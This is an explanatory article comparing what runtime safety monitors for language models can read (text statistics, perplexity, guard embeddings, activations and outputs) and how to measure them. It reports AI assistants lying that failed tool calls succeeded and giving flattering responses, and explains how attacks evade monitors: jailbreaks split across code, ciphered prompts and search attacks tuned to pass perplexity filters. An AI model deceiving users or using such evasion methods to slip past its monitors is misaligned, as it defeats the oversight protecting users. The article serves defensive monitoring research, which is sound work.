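# What a Runtime Safety Monitor Should Watch: Text, Guard Embeddings, Activations or Outputs

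## What a monitor can read, and the two questions it can ask

A runtime safety monitor is a program that watches a large language model while people use it and raises an alarm when a conversation looks harmful or unlike anything the monitor's builders prepared it for. An alarm might block a reply or send the conversation to a slower, more careful checker or to a person. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training fails often enough that they also add monitors. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), separate classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for frontier models, the most capable ones in use.

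The deployed model being monitored is the *policy model*. The monitor works from a *representation* of the conversation, and its builder must choose one of four: statistics of the raw text, the internal vectors of a separate safety classifier, the internal vectors of the policy model, or the policy model's outputs. The choice affects which problems the monitor can detect, how early it can detect them, and who can build it.

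### One conversation, four reading points

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) includes parts of a simulated session between a user and an agent, a language model that can run commands. The user presents the job as the routine retirement of a billing system and has the agent check which machines it can reach. The user then asks the agent to overwrite the accounting database with random bytes so that nobody can recover the contents.

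That message arrives as text, which the system cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). A monitor can already compute properties such as its length, language or perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token, so it is high when the wording is improbable under that model.

A copy of the text goes to a *guard model*, a separate model that scores how unsafe a conversation is. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built theirs in the usual way, by adding a classifier to a pre-trained language model and training it on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Just before producing its score, the guard model computes a long vector, the *guard embedding*. The last step reduces that vector to one number, the *guard score*, which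 estimates the probability of harm. Conversations with quite different embeddings can therefore get the same score.

The same text also goes to the policy model, which computes a vector at each layer for each token. These vectors are its *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one property from them. The policy model uses the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, then samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Its *outputs* are these probabilities and the resulting response text, including any visible reasoning. The monitor in *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), built for models that choose among listed options, uses the entropy of the probabilities, the largest probability and the gap between the top two.

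| What the monitor reads | When it first exists | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text statistics | When the user's message arrives | The text |
| Guard embedding and score | Once the guard model has read the message | The text and a guard model |
| Activations | While the policy model reads the message | The policy model's weights and control of the servers that run it |
| Next-token probabilities | When the policy model finishes reading the message | An interface that exposes them |
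| Response text | Only as the policy model writes it | The text |

Every input except the response text is available before the policy model writes anything. Only activations require access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through an API can build every monitor in the table except one on activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) adds that text-level guards are easier to reuse when the policy model changes, but they cannot read its internal state before it answers.

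A monitor that reads only the prompt can miss an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who scatter a forbidden question across the functions of a harmless-looking program and ask the model to reassemble it. The attack often becomes apparent only once the model starts to answer. Other attackers have the model reply in riddles that look harmless when read without the prompt. Anthropic's team therefore moved to a classifier that reads the prompt and then the response in batches, keeping the prompt as context. Human attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair of separate input and output classifiers. A monitor can also track text statistics, guard embeddings or activations in this way as the response grows.

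A system also doesn't have to deliver a response as the model writes it. The system in *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) holds back the whole response until generation ends, so it can still discard all of it after a late alarm. Alfano and colleagues release each token once its score has arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a processor with the model, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

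### Harmful, or merely unfamiliar

A builder can design a monitor around either of two questions, which Feng and colleagues phrase as "is this safe?" and "is this something I've seen before?". To answer the first, the builder trains a classifier on examples labeled safe or unsafe. To answer the second, the builder fits an *anomaly detector* to normal data only. The detector flags anything far from that data, for instance by Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean in units of the data's own spread.

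An input can be harmful but familiar, such as a conversation in which an assistant complies with a request for dangerous help like those in the guard model's training data. The guard model of Feng and colleagues flagged 90.8% of such conversations. An anomaly detector may miss them because their language, format and subject can all match everyday traffic. An input can also be harmless but unfamiliar, such as an innocent English conversation translated into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of these, but with a Mahalanobis detector added, the monitor flagged 98.4%. That fell to 7.6% after the team put just 20 Swahili conversations into the detector's reference data.

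The case for checking whether an input is new rests on inputs that are both new and harmful. The benchmark includes conversations in which the assistant lies about its tools, for example by telling the user that a failed call succeeded. Every function call in the training data had worked and carried a safe label, and the guard model caught 0.6% of the lies. Adding the Mahalanobis detector raised that to only 2.7%. The detector helped much more with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, raising recall from 46.3% to 64.7%. Whether a detector can identify a conversation as unfamiliar evidently depends on the representation.

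### One conversation, or a window of traffic

An operator can also ask whether the last thousand conversations, taken together, differ from the inputs the monitor was calibrated on. Such a change is called a *distribution shift*. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) connects this task to anomaly detection, which is the problem when there is only one new example. With many examples, the problem becomes a *two-sample test*, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution.

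Some misuse is visible only at this level. In a model extraction attack, someone sends a service many queries and trains a copy of the model on the answers. Any one query may be an ordinary medical question or a sentence in the style of Wikipedia. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that turns each query into a vector with a sentence encoder and compares windows of 1,500 queries with past benign traffic. It compares them using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a kernel-based distance between two sets of vectors. The detector caught every window made up entirely of attack queries, 93.7% of windows in which one query in ten was an attack, and 59.0% of those with one in twenty. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of benign windows.

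That last figure is oddly low, since Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of benign comparisons. This is probably because they average each live window's score over 20 reference batches, while the threshold comes from single-pair scores, which vary more. At one in twenty, a rival detector based on Mahalanobis distance caught more (70.5%) but flagged 14.2% of benign windows.

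A window alarm does not identify harmful queries, and the window may contain none. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that real prompts shift markedly over time, between user groups and across regions, so an operator who blocked users on every window alarm would be blocking them because of ordinary drift. Window tests also cannot replace judging each conversation individually, because one catastrophic conversation among 1,500 barely changes the window's distribution.

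### How to measure a monitor

For single conversations, the most useful figure is *recall at a fixed false positive rate*, which is the share of harmful conversations a monitor flags when its threshold is set to flag a fixed share of safe ones. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of safe, familiar conversations score above it, then count how many unsafe ones do. The Swahili conversations are not counted in that 1%, so a monitor can meet its false-alarm target and still flag nearly all of them. On a service with a million safe conversations a day, 1% means 10,000 false alarms, so deployed systems need a much lower rate. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor.

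Many papers report *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But it averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested an activation monitor on agents exposed to hidden instructions meant to hijack them. Although the monitor's AUROC was 0.92, at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The test was small, and Gao's protocol required at least 40 such cases.

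The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per case. Each of Gao's cases contained ten attempts, and an alarm on any of them counted as an alarm for the case. If a harmless task gives a monitor n independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability p, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 5% and n = 10, that is 40.1%. This is why Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds on whole sessions.

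Establishing a low false positive rate also requires many safe cases. If an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent safe cases, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. Gao calculates that m must be at least 59 for 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 5%. The same formula gives 299 for a 1% rate and about 6,000 for 0.05%.

A monitor that runs continuously on a stream needs measures that involve time. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) defines the *false-alarm rate of a stream* as one divided by the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. *Detection latency* is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. Reducing one increases the other. In the paper's example, the mean of a noisy signal moves from 0 to 0.1, a tenth of its standard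 deviation, at observation 500. A detector that accumulates evidence until it crosses a threshold of 2 sounds the alarm 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1 it would react sooner, but it gives a false alarm at observation 112.

When the permitted false-alarm rate α is small, the worst-case average delay cannot fall much below |log α| / D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per observation that the new distribution has replaced the old one. In the example, D is 0.005, so allowing one false alarm per 1,000 observations implies a minimum delay of roughly 1,400 observations. The delay of 60 came from a single run with a much looser threshold. Doubling the size of the shift would cut this minimum to a quarter.

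Within one conversation, latency is the number of tokens between the start of the harmful part and the alarm. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded jailbreaks, most detections came before the answer began.

### Why the text holds the most information, and why that may not help

Suppose users send only four messages, A, B, C and D, each 25% of the time. Later A and C rise to 40% each, and B and D fall to 10% each. The *total variation distance* between the old and new traffic is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is 30%. If a test flags messages by looking at one message at a time, the share of new traffic it flags can exceed the share of old traffic it flags by at most this distance. Flagging A and C reaches that maximum, since it flags 80% of the new traffic and 50% of the old.

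A monitor that sees only a summary can miss the shift, depending on which messages the summary merges. If it merges A with B and C with D, old and new traffic both split 50/50, so the shift is undetectable. If it merges A with C and B with D, the split moves from 50/50 to 80/20, which preserves the full 30-point distance. No summary can raise the distance above 30 points, because merging messages adds their differences, and differences of opposite sign cancel. *Adversarial Correctness and Privacy for Probabilistic Data Structures* (2022) proves in a few lines that, for any function f, the distance between f(old) and f(new) is at most the distance between old and new. The version in *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) also covers functions with random noise.

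With fixed weights, the guard embedding, the guard score, the activations and the next-token probabilities are all deterministic functions of the text, so none of them can separate old traffic from new better than the text can. Gao similarly argues that activations add nothing about harm for an ideal reader of the policy model's full input. These claims hold only if "the text" covers everything that went into the computation, including hidden instructions, and the functions stay the same. An update to the policy model changes its activations even when the traffic has not changed.

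The inequality describes an ideal observer who knows both distributions. A real monitor has to estimate them from samples, and raw text has an enormous number of possible values. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) shows that telling apart two unknown distributions over n values, whose absolute differences sum to at least ε, takes a number of samples proportional to the larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and n^(1/2)/ε². Ignoring constants, with ε = 0.1 that is about 215,000 samples for a million values and about 140 for two.

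Reducing the number of values a monitor tracks makes a change easier to detect only if the reduction preserves that change. *On Distribution Testing in the Conditional Sampling Model* (2020) contains a construction that isolates this effect. Suppose there are m pairs of messages, all equally common at first, and then one message in each pair becomes slightly more frequent, by a fraction ε, while the other becomes less frequent by the same amount. A tester who does not know which message in each pair became more frequent needs on the order of √m/ε² samples to detect the change. If a summary separated the messages that became more frequent from those that became less frequent, the tester would only need to detect that one group's share had moved away from a half. That takes on the order of 1/ε² samples regardless of the number of pairs, so with a million pairs the summary reduces the number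 of samples needed by a factor of about a thousand.

The monitor has no such summary, but a trained network may come close to providing one, because its training has taught it to merge inputs that differ in irrelevant ways and to separate those that differ in ways that matter. On images this often works. Rabanser and colleagues applied many artificial shifts to two standard image collections and tested for them in several representations. With 50 new images, tests on a trained classifier's class probabilities detected the shift 47% of the time, compared with 26% for tests on raw pixels, which needed 500 images to reach 47%. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) has since reproduced the benchmark's published results. Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues (2019), in *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning*, likewise cut missed detections by up to 35 percentage points on audio, photographs and brain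 scans by testing in a network's hidden layer.

Neither set of experiments used text. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that their approach is no defence against an adversary, who could shift the inputs while leaving the representation unchanged. Their results show that a summary can leave out too much. When they kept only the classifier's predicted label, not its probabilities, detection with 10,000 images fell to 57%, below the 72% reached with raw pixels.

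## The case for statistics of the raw text

A monitor built on text statistics needs nothing from the policy model, so it keeps working when the provider replaces that model. (If the monitor also reads responses, a new model with a different writing style can still shift them.)

The statistics also take little computation and are easy to inspect. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) argue this for a table of how often each token follows another in a trillion tokens of text. Looking up a pair doesn't require a graphics processor. When a prompt scores as strange, anyone can see which pair raised the score and how rare it is. They also prefer a table because attackers can craft inputs that mislead a neural network.

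The full text holds at least as much information as any other representation, but a statistic such as its length or perplexity is a single number and can discard far more than an embedding does. The case for text statistics must therefore depend on how well they work for the compute they need.

### Counting characters and tokens

The simplest statistics are the length of a message, the share of its characters that come from each alphabet, and the frequencies of its characters and tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses a statistic of this kind, the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers have long tokens for strings that are common in their training text, so they split plain English into a few long tokens and enciphered text into many short ones. In one example from the paper, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar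 cipher shifts every letter by three places, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for flagging text with the tokenizer in this example is 2.92.

In one test, about 20,000 English prompts were encoded in five ways, including Base64, reversed text and the Caesar cipher. With one threshold per tokenizer, the average separated plain prompts from each kind of encoded prompt with 99.1% to 99.8% accuracy. This is useful because a policy model can often decode a cipher that its guard model cannot. The system has to tokenize the prompt anyway, so the check adds almost no computation.

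Accuracy doesn't determine the false-alarm rate, though. With equal numbers of plain and encoded prompts, 99.6% accuracy could mean flagging up to 0.8% of the plain ones, while Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged only 0.05% of all traffic. The statistic also misclassifies Chinese and Arabic text as ciphers. Zychlinski and Kainan correct for this with a second, older tokenizer that breaks characters outside the Latin alphabet into meaningless fragments, which reveals that the text is in another script. To detect a cipher hidden inside ordinary text, they compute the average over a sliding window of five tokens.

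Word frequencies can reveal much subtler changes if the operator already has examples of the new traffic. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trained a simple classifier on word counts to tell one collection of English texts from another, such as film reviews from reviews of businesses. Its AUROC was at least 0.967 on all 12 domain shifts they tried. They meant this result as an upper bound, because a monitor that judges single conversations has no examples of a shift before it happens. An operator comparing last week's traffic with this week's does have them. The text therefore often contains plenty of evidence of a shift, but it is hard to know in advance which words to count.

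### Perplexity and how it dilutes

Perplexity avoids that choice by measuring how improbable the whole text is. The operator picks a *reference model*, a language model that stays fixed and serves only to score text. If the reference model gives a token probability p, the token's surprise is −log p, measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. The perplexity of a text x of n tokens is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ),

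the exponential of its average surprise. A perplexity of 7.4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

Dividing by n lets an operator compare texts of different lengths, but it also dilutes the effect of a short improbable passage. Suppose a 500-token conversation averages 2.0 nats per token, a perplexity of about 7.4. Replacing 10 average tokens with 10 of 8 nats each, to which the model gave a probability of about 1 in 3,000, adds 60 nats to the total but raises the average only to 2.12 and the perplexity to 8.3. A change of topic could easily raise the perplexity as much. Feng and colleagues saw this dilution in the conversations where an assistant lies about its tools, in which only a few tokens were improbable.

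One reply is to score every run of, say, 10 consecutive tokens and base the alarm on the highest score. A window covering exactly the 10 unusual tokens averages 8 nats per token, a perplexity of about 2,980, while a window covering only five of them averages 5 nats, a perplexity of about 148.

A monitor can go further and use the single most surprising token, so that no other tokens dilute the signal. But surnames, typing errors and product codes in ordinary text can also be surprising. If one ordinary token in a thousand reaches 8 nats, and these tokens occur independently, 39% of harmless 500-token conversations contain at least one. The threshold must therefore be higher, especially for longer conversations. This is less of a problem with a 10-token window, because a lone typing error at 8 nats raises its average by only 0.6 nats.

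Boreiko and colleagues chose windows of eight tokens and set the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. The resulting threshold, 38,276, is far higher than the perplexities above because a table that predicts each token from only the preceding one gives text a much higher perplexity than a neural language model does.

### An early result against perplexity

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) concluded that perplexity is a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs. They fine-tuned one model to summarise BBC articles and trained another to translate English into French, then gave both text from other sources. The perplexity distributions for familiar and unfamiliar text overlapped heavily.

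For the summariser, AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.91 on online stories, forum threads and chat dialogues, but 0.665 on articles from a mix of other news publishers. It was 0.424 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, so those articles tended to look more normal than the BBC articles. Results were worse for the translation model, with AUROCs from 0.343 to 0.657 across nine test sets.

These numbers are weaker evidence about text statistics than they seem, because Ren and colleagues measured the perplexity of the summary or translation under the model that produced it, not the perplexity of the incoming text under a separate reference model. A model can be confident in a bad output. A common failure of the BBC summariser was to condense a CNN article to "All images are copyrighted", and a stock sentence like that may well have low perplexity. Perplexity carried some information about quality on familiar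 inputs. Its rank correlation with human ratings of the summaries was 0.256 on BBC articles, but only 0.068 on chat dialogues.

### Comparing two models

A text can have high perplexity because it is unlike normal traffic, or merely because it is full of names and numbers that no model could predict. To separate the two, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score each text twice. They take a pre-trained base model and a copy fine-tuned on normal data, and compute the *likelihood ratio*

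S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x).

A high ratio marks a text as unfamiliar. The logarithm of S is a sum over tokens, so tokens that are equally improbable under both models cancel out. Suppose the normal data are legal documents. A rare surname with a negative log-probability of 9 nats under both models adds nothing to log S. A legal phrase with a negative log-probability of 6 nats under the base model and 2 under the fine-tuned one lowers log S by 4.

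The idea has a basis in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which the best test between two known distributions compares the probabilities they give to the data. An operator doesn't know the distribution of unfamiliar text, and using plain likelihood amounts to assuming that every possible string is equally likely. Using the base model means assuming that unfamiliar text will still be human language, which is a better assumption.

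Zhang and colleagues tested this with several open models. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the AUROCs included these:

| Normal text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Five kinds of assistant request | Two other kinds | 0.912 | 0.993 |
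| 150 kinds of assistant request | Requests outside them | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary Enron emails | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The top row overstates the ratio's advantage. "Likelihood" here is the probability of the whole text, which falls with every added token, so short review sentences scored as more normal than long newsgroup posts. Perplexity corrects for length and should avoid much of this error. The comparisons among assistant requests probably show more fairly what the ratio adds.

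The ratio was outperformed on text messages, where spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters. These misspellings depart from ordinary language, so both models assign them low probability and the ratio cancels much of the evidence. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the comparison model on examples of spam, AUROC on text messages rose to 1.000, but an operator looking for unforeseen problems has no such examples.

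Short questions are also difficult. With a model fine-tuned on legal text, the ratio separated general reading-comprehension questions from legal ones with an AUROC of 0.246 when computed on the question alone, and 0.908 when computed on the answer the model generated. But using the answer means monitoring the policy model's outputs, so the operator loses the independence from the policy model that was the main attraction of text statistics.

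In all these tests, the normal data came from a fairly narrow source. A general assistant receives text on almost every subject, so a model fine-tuned on its traffic may differ too little from the base model for the ratio to work as well. The operator also has to train one model and run two, which takes much more work than a table lookup.

### Where perplexity filters stand

Developers first proposed perplexity filters against attacks such as GCG, which uses a model's gradients to search for a string that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. These strings usually look like gibberish. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas, who designed an early filter, found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000, according to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026). A perplexity threshold alone also flagged ordinary prompts, so Alon and Kamfonas trained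 a classifier on both perplexity and length. They acknowledged that their method fails on jailbreaks written by people.

Filters still work well against gibberish. Boreiko and colleagues built one that reduced the success of GCG and a stronger attack based on random search to nearly zero when the attacker didn't account for it. They then restricted both attacks to strings that pass the filter. Across ten models, the adapted random search succeeded on 82% of harmful requests on average, compared with 89% for the original attack with no filter.

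On Llama 2 7B, the table-based filter and a neural filter that used the model's own perplexity over a window each cut the success rate of random search from 90% to 62%. With the neural filter, the attack needed about seven times as much computation as with no filter, compared with 1.5 times for the table. Every attack designed to pass the windowed filter also passed a filter that averaged perplexity over the whole prompt.

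A stricter threshold helps more. When Boreiko and colleagues let the filter reject 5% of ordinary text, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on the same model. But that false alarm rate is far too high for a deployed system. Perplexity filters are therefore a first layer that takes little compute, stops careless attackers and slows down careful ones.

### New languages, new subjects and fluent harm

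Whether text statistics detect a new language depends on the statistic. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests and ran them through a filter they had built from a nominally English collection. It rejected 68.7% of the requests in Finnish, 29.0% in German, 1.0% in Russian and none in Chinese. The filter probably missed the Chinese requests because the tokenizer splits many Chinese characters into a small set of recurring byte tokens, so few token pairs look rare. Checking which script a text uses would identify Chinese immediately but would miss Swahili, which uses Latin letters. A guard model combined with perplexity flagged only 10.9% of Feng and colleagues' Swahili conversations.

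Perplexity is better at detecting a change of domain or style within English. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on one collection of texts and used its perplexity to detect texts from another. AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 over the 12 changes of domain and exceeded 0.75 in all but one. It was lower when the style stayed the same and only the subject changed, at 0.60 for new categories of news story and 0.75 for new categories of encyclopedia entry. When people made small edits to film reviews to reverse their verdicts, AUROC was 0.535, barely better than guessing.

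Harmful requests in fluent language are the hardest for text statistics to detect. In the translation test, the filter flagged only one of the 300 requests in the original English. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, most of them role-plays, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, and tried them on six open models. A perplexity filter with a 10-token window flagged none of the prompts at any of five thresholds. Of the 3,000 resulting records, 346 were successful jailbreaks.

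The 3,000 records provide only about 100 prompts' worth of evidence, because the filter reads only the prompt and the same 100 prompts recur for every model and threshold. If the 100 were a random sample, zero alarms would still be compatible with a detection rate of up to 3%. But although the attackers had not tried to evade the filter, their prompts had perplexities at or below those of ordinary requests, so lowering the threshold would flag harmless requests first.

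Low perplexity does not show that a text is normal, either. Arora and colleagues also tried their detector on an existing stress test, which uses pairs of sentences and adds "and true is true" five times to one sentence in each pair. AUROC fell to 0.196 because the repetition made the altered text more predictable than the original. An attacker could pad a strange request in the same way to lower its average perplexity, though a windowed filter would still score the strange part separately. For requests that are fluent throughout, Pratap and colleagues recommend screening for the user's intent, for example with embeddings.

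## The case for a guard model's embeddings

Pratap and colleagues recommend screening for intent with embeddings, which a model must compute. A guard model is an obvious candidate because its developers have already trained it to separate harmful conversations from harmless ones that use many of the same words.

### From labelled conversations to a vector

Training a guard model starts with a written policy on what counts as unsafe. The policy in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has nine categories, including violence, self-harm and copyright violation. The team collected more than 1.19 million prompts and responses to match this policy. People labelled some of these, and larger Qwen models labelled others by vote. Models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team used base models to generate them. It also paired prompts such as "How to make a bomb"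 and "How to make a cake" so that the guard would not learn to treat "make" as a warning sign.

The developers then fine-tune a pre-trained language model on the labels. Some guards write out their verdict as text. Others replace the part of the model that predicts the next token with a small classifier, as Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) did in *HaloGuard 2.0*. If h is the final-layer vector at the latest token, their guard computes the two probabilities, safe and unsafe, as

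softmax(Wh + b),

where W has two rows of 1,024 weights and b has two entries. With only two outcomes, the probability of "unsafe" simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(u·h + c)),

where u is the "unsafe" row of W minus the "safe" row, and c is the same difference for b. The embedding h has 1,024 numbers, but the score depends on only one weighted sum of them. Moving h at right angles to u leaves the score unchanged, and in 1,024 dimensions there are 1,023 independent ways to do that.

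In these models, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole conversation. Feng and colleagues add that a guard's classifier usually uses this vector during training, so training shapes it most directly. The guard in *UniGuard* (2026) instead combines all the final-layer vectors in a learned weighted average.

Some directions that don't affect the score can carry information about the kind of harm. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a streaming guard with separate classifiers for severity and category, both of which read the same final vector. The vector therefore has to differ between, for example, instructions for an assault and the text of a pirated novel, even if both get the same severity.

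### What a monitor gains

Distances between guard embeddings should depend more on risk and less on wording than distances between general-purpose embeddings do. The bomb and cake prompts are nearly identical as strings, but a good guard has to place them on opposite sides of its boundary between safe and unsafe.

Like text statistics, guard embeddings work with a closed policy model. A conversation's embedding also stays the same when the provider replaces that model.

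A guard model's embedding contains information beyond its score that is useful in practice. Feng and colleagues caught more jailbreaks with the help of a Mahalanobis detector, which used the same vector that the guard had used to compute its score.

If the guard is already running, the detector adds very little computation. With 1,024 coordinates, one Mahalanobis distance takes about a million multiplications, while a guard with 800 million parameters needs roughly 800 million to process one token. An operator without a guard would have to run one as well. Lenin and colleagues report that their guard, which is about that size, processes some 2,700 response tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor while monitoring 64 responses at once.

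The operator needs access to the guard's internals, which a hosted guard that returns only a score does not provide. If the weights are open, even a guard that writes its verdicts as text has a usable final-layer vector. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, took vectors of 4,096 numbers from Llama Guard 3 and of 3,584 numbers from ShieldGemma.

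### From a fitted Gaussian to a distance

To judge one conversation at a time, an operator collects the embeddings of many safe conversations and fits a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. The fit consists of a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. For embeddings of D numbers, the density at h is

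p(h) = (2π)^(−D/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. Taking the negative logarithm gives

−log p(h) = ½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) + ½ log |Σ| + ½ D log 2π.

The last two terms are the same for every conversation, so only the first affects the ranking. The Mahalanobis distance d is defined by

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

so flagging the conversations with the largest d is the same as flagging those with the lowest density.

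Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, one that rises with talk of drugs and one that rises with talk of medical care. In normal traffic the two tend to rise together. Let the mean be (0, 0), let each coordinate have a variance of 5, and let the covariance between them be 4. Then for a point (x, y),

d² = (5x² − 8xy + 5y²) / 9.

Conversation A, at (3, 3), includes a lot of discussion of both drugs and medical care. Conversation B, at (3, −3), includes just as much about drugs but unusually little about medical care. Both are at a Euclidean distance of √18, or about 4.24, from the mean.

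| | Position | Euclidean distance | d² | Mahalanobis distance | Share of normal traffic at least as far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 2 | 1.41 | 37% |
| Conversation B | (3, −3) | 4.24 | 18 | 4.24 | 0.012% |

The last column is calculated from e^(−d²/2), the share of a two-dimensional Gaussian's mass that lies beyond distance d. A threshold of 3.03 would give a false positive rate of 1% and flag only B. Checking each coordinate separately could not distinguish the two conversations, because every coordinate is 1.34 standard deviations from its mean in both.

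Real embeddings may not be Gaussian. Li, Zhu and colleagues (*How is BERT surprised?*, 2021) fitted Gaussians to the layers of general language models to find anomalous words in sentences. They chose Gaussians because they make the fewest assumptions for a given mean and covariance. Mixtures of Gaussians and another kind of anomaly detector did not work significantly better. An operator should still set the threshold on held-out safe conversations instead of trusting the formula, especially since Σ is much harder to estimate with thousands of coordinates than with two.

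### The same vectors in a window test

For a window test, the operator keeps a reference set of embeddings and compares it with the embeddings of the latest conversations, for instance using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A simpler test compares guard scores using the *KS statistic*, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. But if users switch from asking about recipes to tax returns and the guard scores both near zero, the score distribution barely changes, even though the embeddings may shift.

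Leong ran an MMD test on the embeddings of four safety classifiers, using windows of 100 prompts and three kinds of shift. The test flagged all 120 shifted streams. On windows with no shift, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% for ShieldGemma to 10% for Llama Guard 3, but each rate comes from only 30 windows. The shifts were easy to detect because the reference prompts were harmless, the new ones were mostly harmful, and each shifted window contained only new prompts. In a larger experiment, a KS test on the scores also eventually raised an alarm in every stream, so these results do not show that embeddings reveal shifts that scores miss.

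### Distinctions that training can erase

Training on safe and unsafe labels does not reward a guard for distinguishing conversations with the same label. Because the training data of Feng and colleagues contained no failed function calls, their guard could give a true report of success and a false one the same embedding without increasing its training loss. If that happens, no detector that reads only the embedding can tell the two apart, whatever distance it uses. The false report would have the same embedding as a familiar safe conversation, so both the guard and the anomaly detector would miss this new kind of harm.

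Feng and colleagues plotted embeddings from one of their larger guards along the main directions of variation. Conversations similar to the training data fell mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Extremely flattering responses and attempts to control the user also fell along this line, while insecure code and lies about tools lay further from it. The team believes training had collapsed distinctions irrelevant to the training set, which would explain why the embeddings of many new failures resembled those of the training data. They did not test this explanation, and a plot of a few directions can hide differences in the others.

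They also report that the Mahalanobis detector helped most on conversations far from the line, but this is true only of relative gains. Recall rose from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 55.7% to 62.2% on extreme flattery. Although insecure code was visibly unusual in the plot, the monitor still missed nearly all of it.

Lenin and colleagues give a clearer example of a guard ignoring a distinction. They tested the first version of their guard on 332 pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which one response turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one, which suggests that it was classifying the prompt they shared. In its training data, 97.8% of unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so it could classify them well without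 using much of the response. These results are based on the guard's scores, and its embeddings may still have captured some of the difference between the responses.

The team's first attempt to fix this with matched pairs raised the 13.9% to 88% but barely improved results on public benchmarks. They think this was partly because different models had written the safe and unsafe responses, so the guard could tell them apart by style. They then had the same model write both responses in each pair, and averaged the corrected guard's weights with the original's. This raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 72.8 to 83.6 across six benchmarks. But they could write such pairs only because they had found the missing distinction, which isn't possible for kinds of harm nobody has foreseen.

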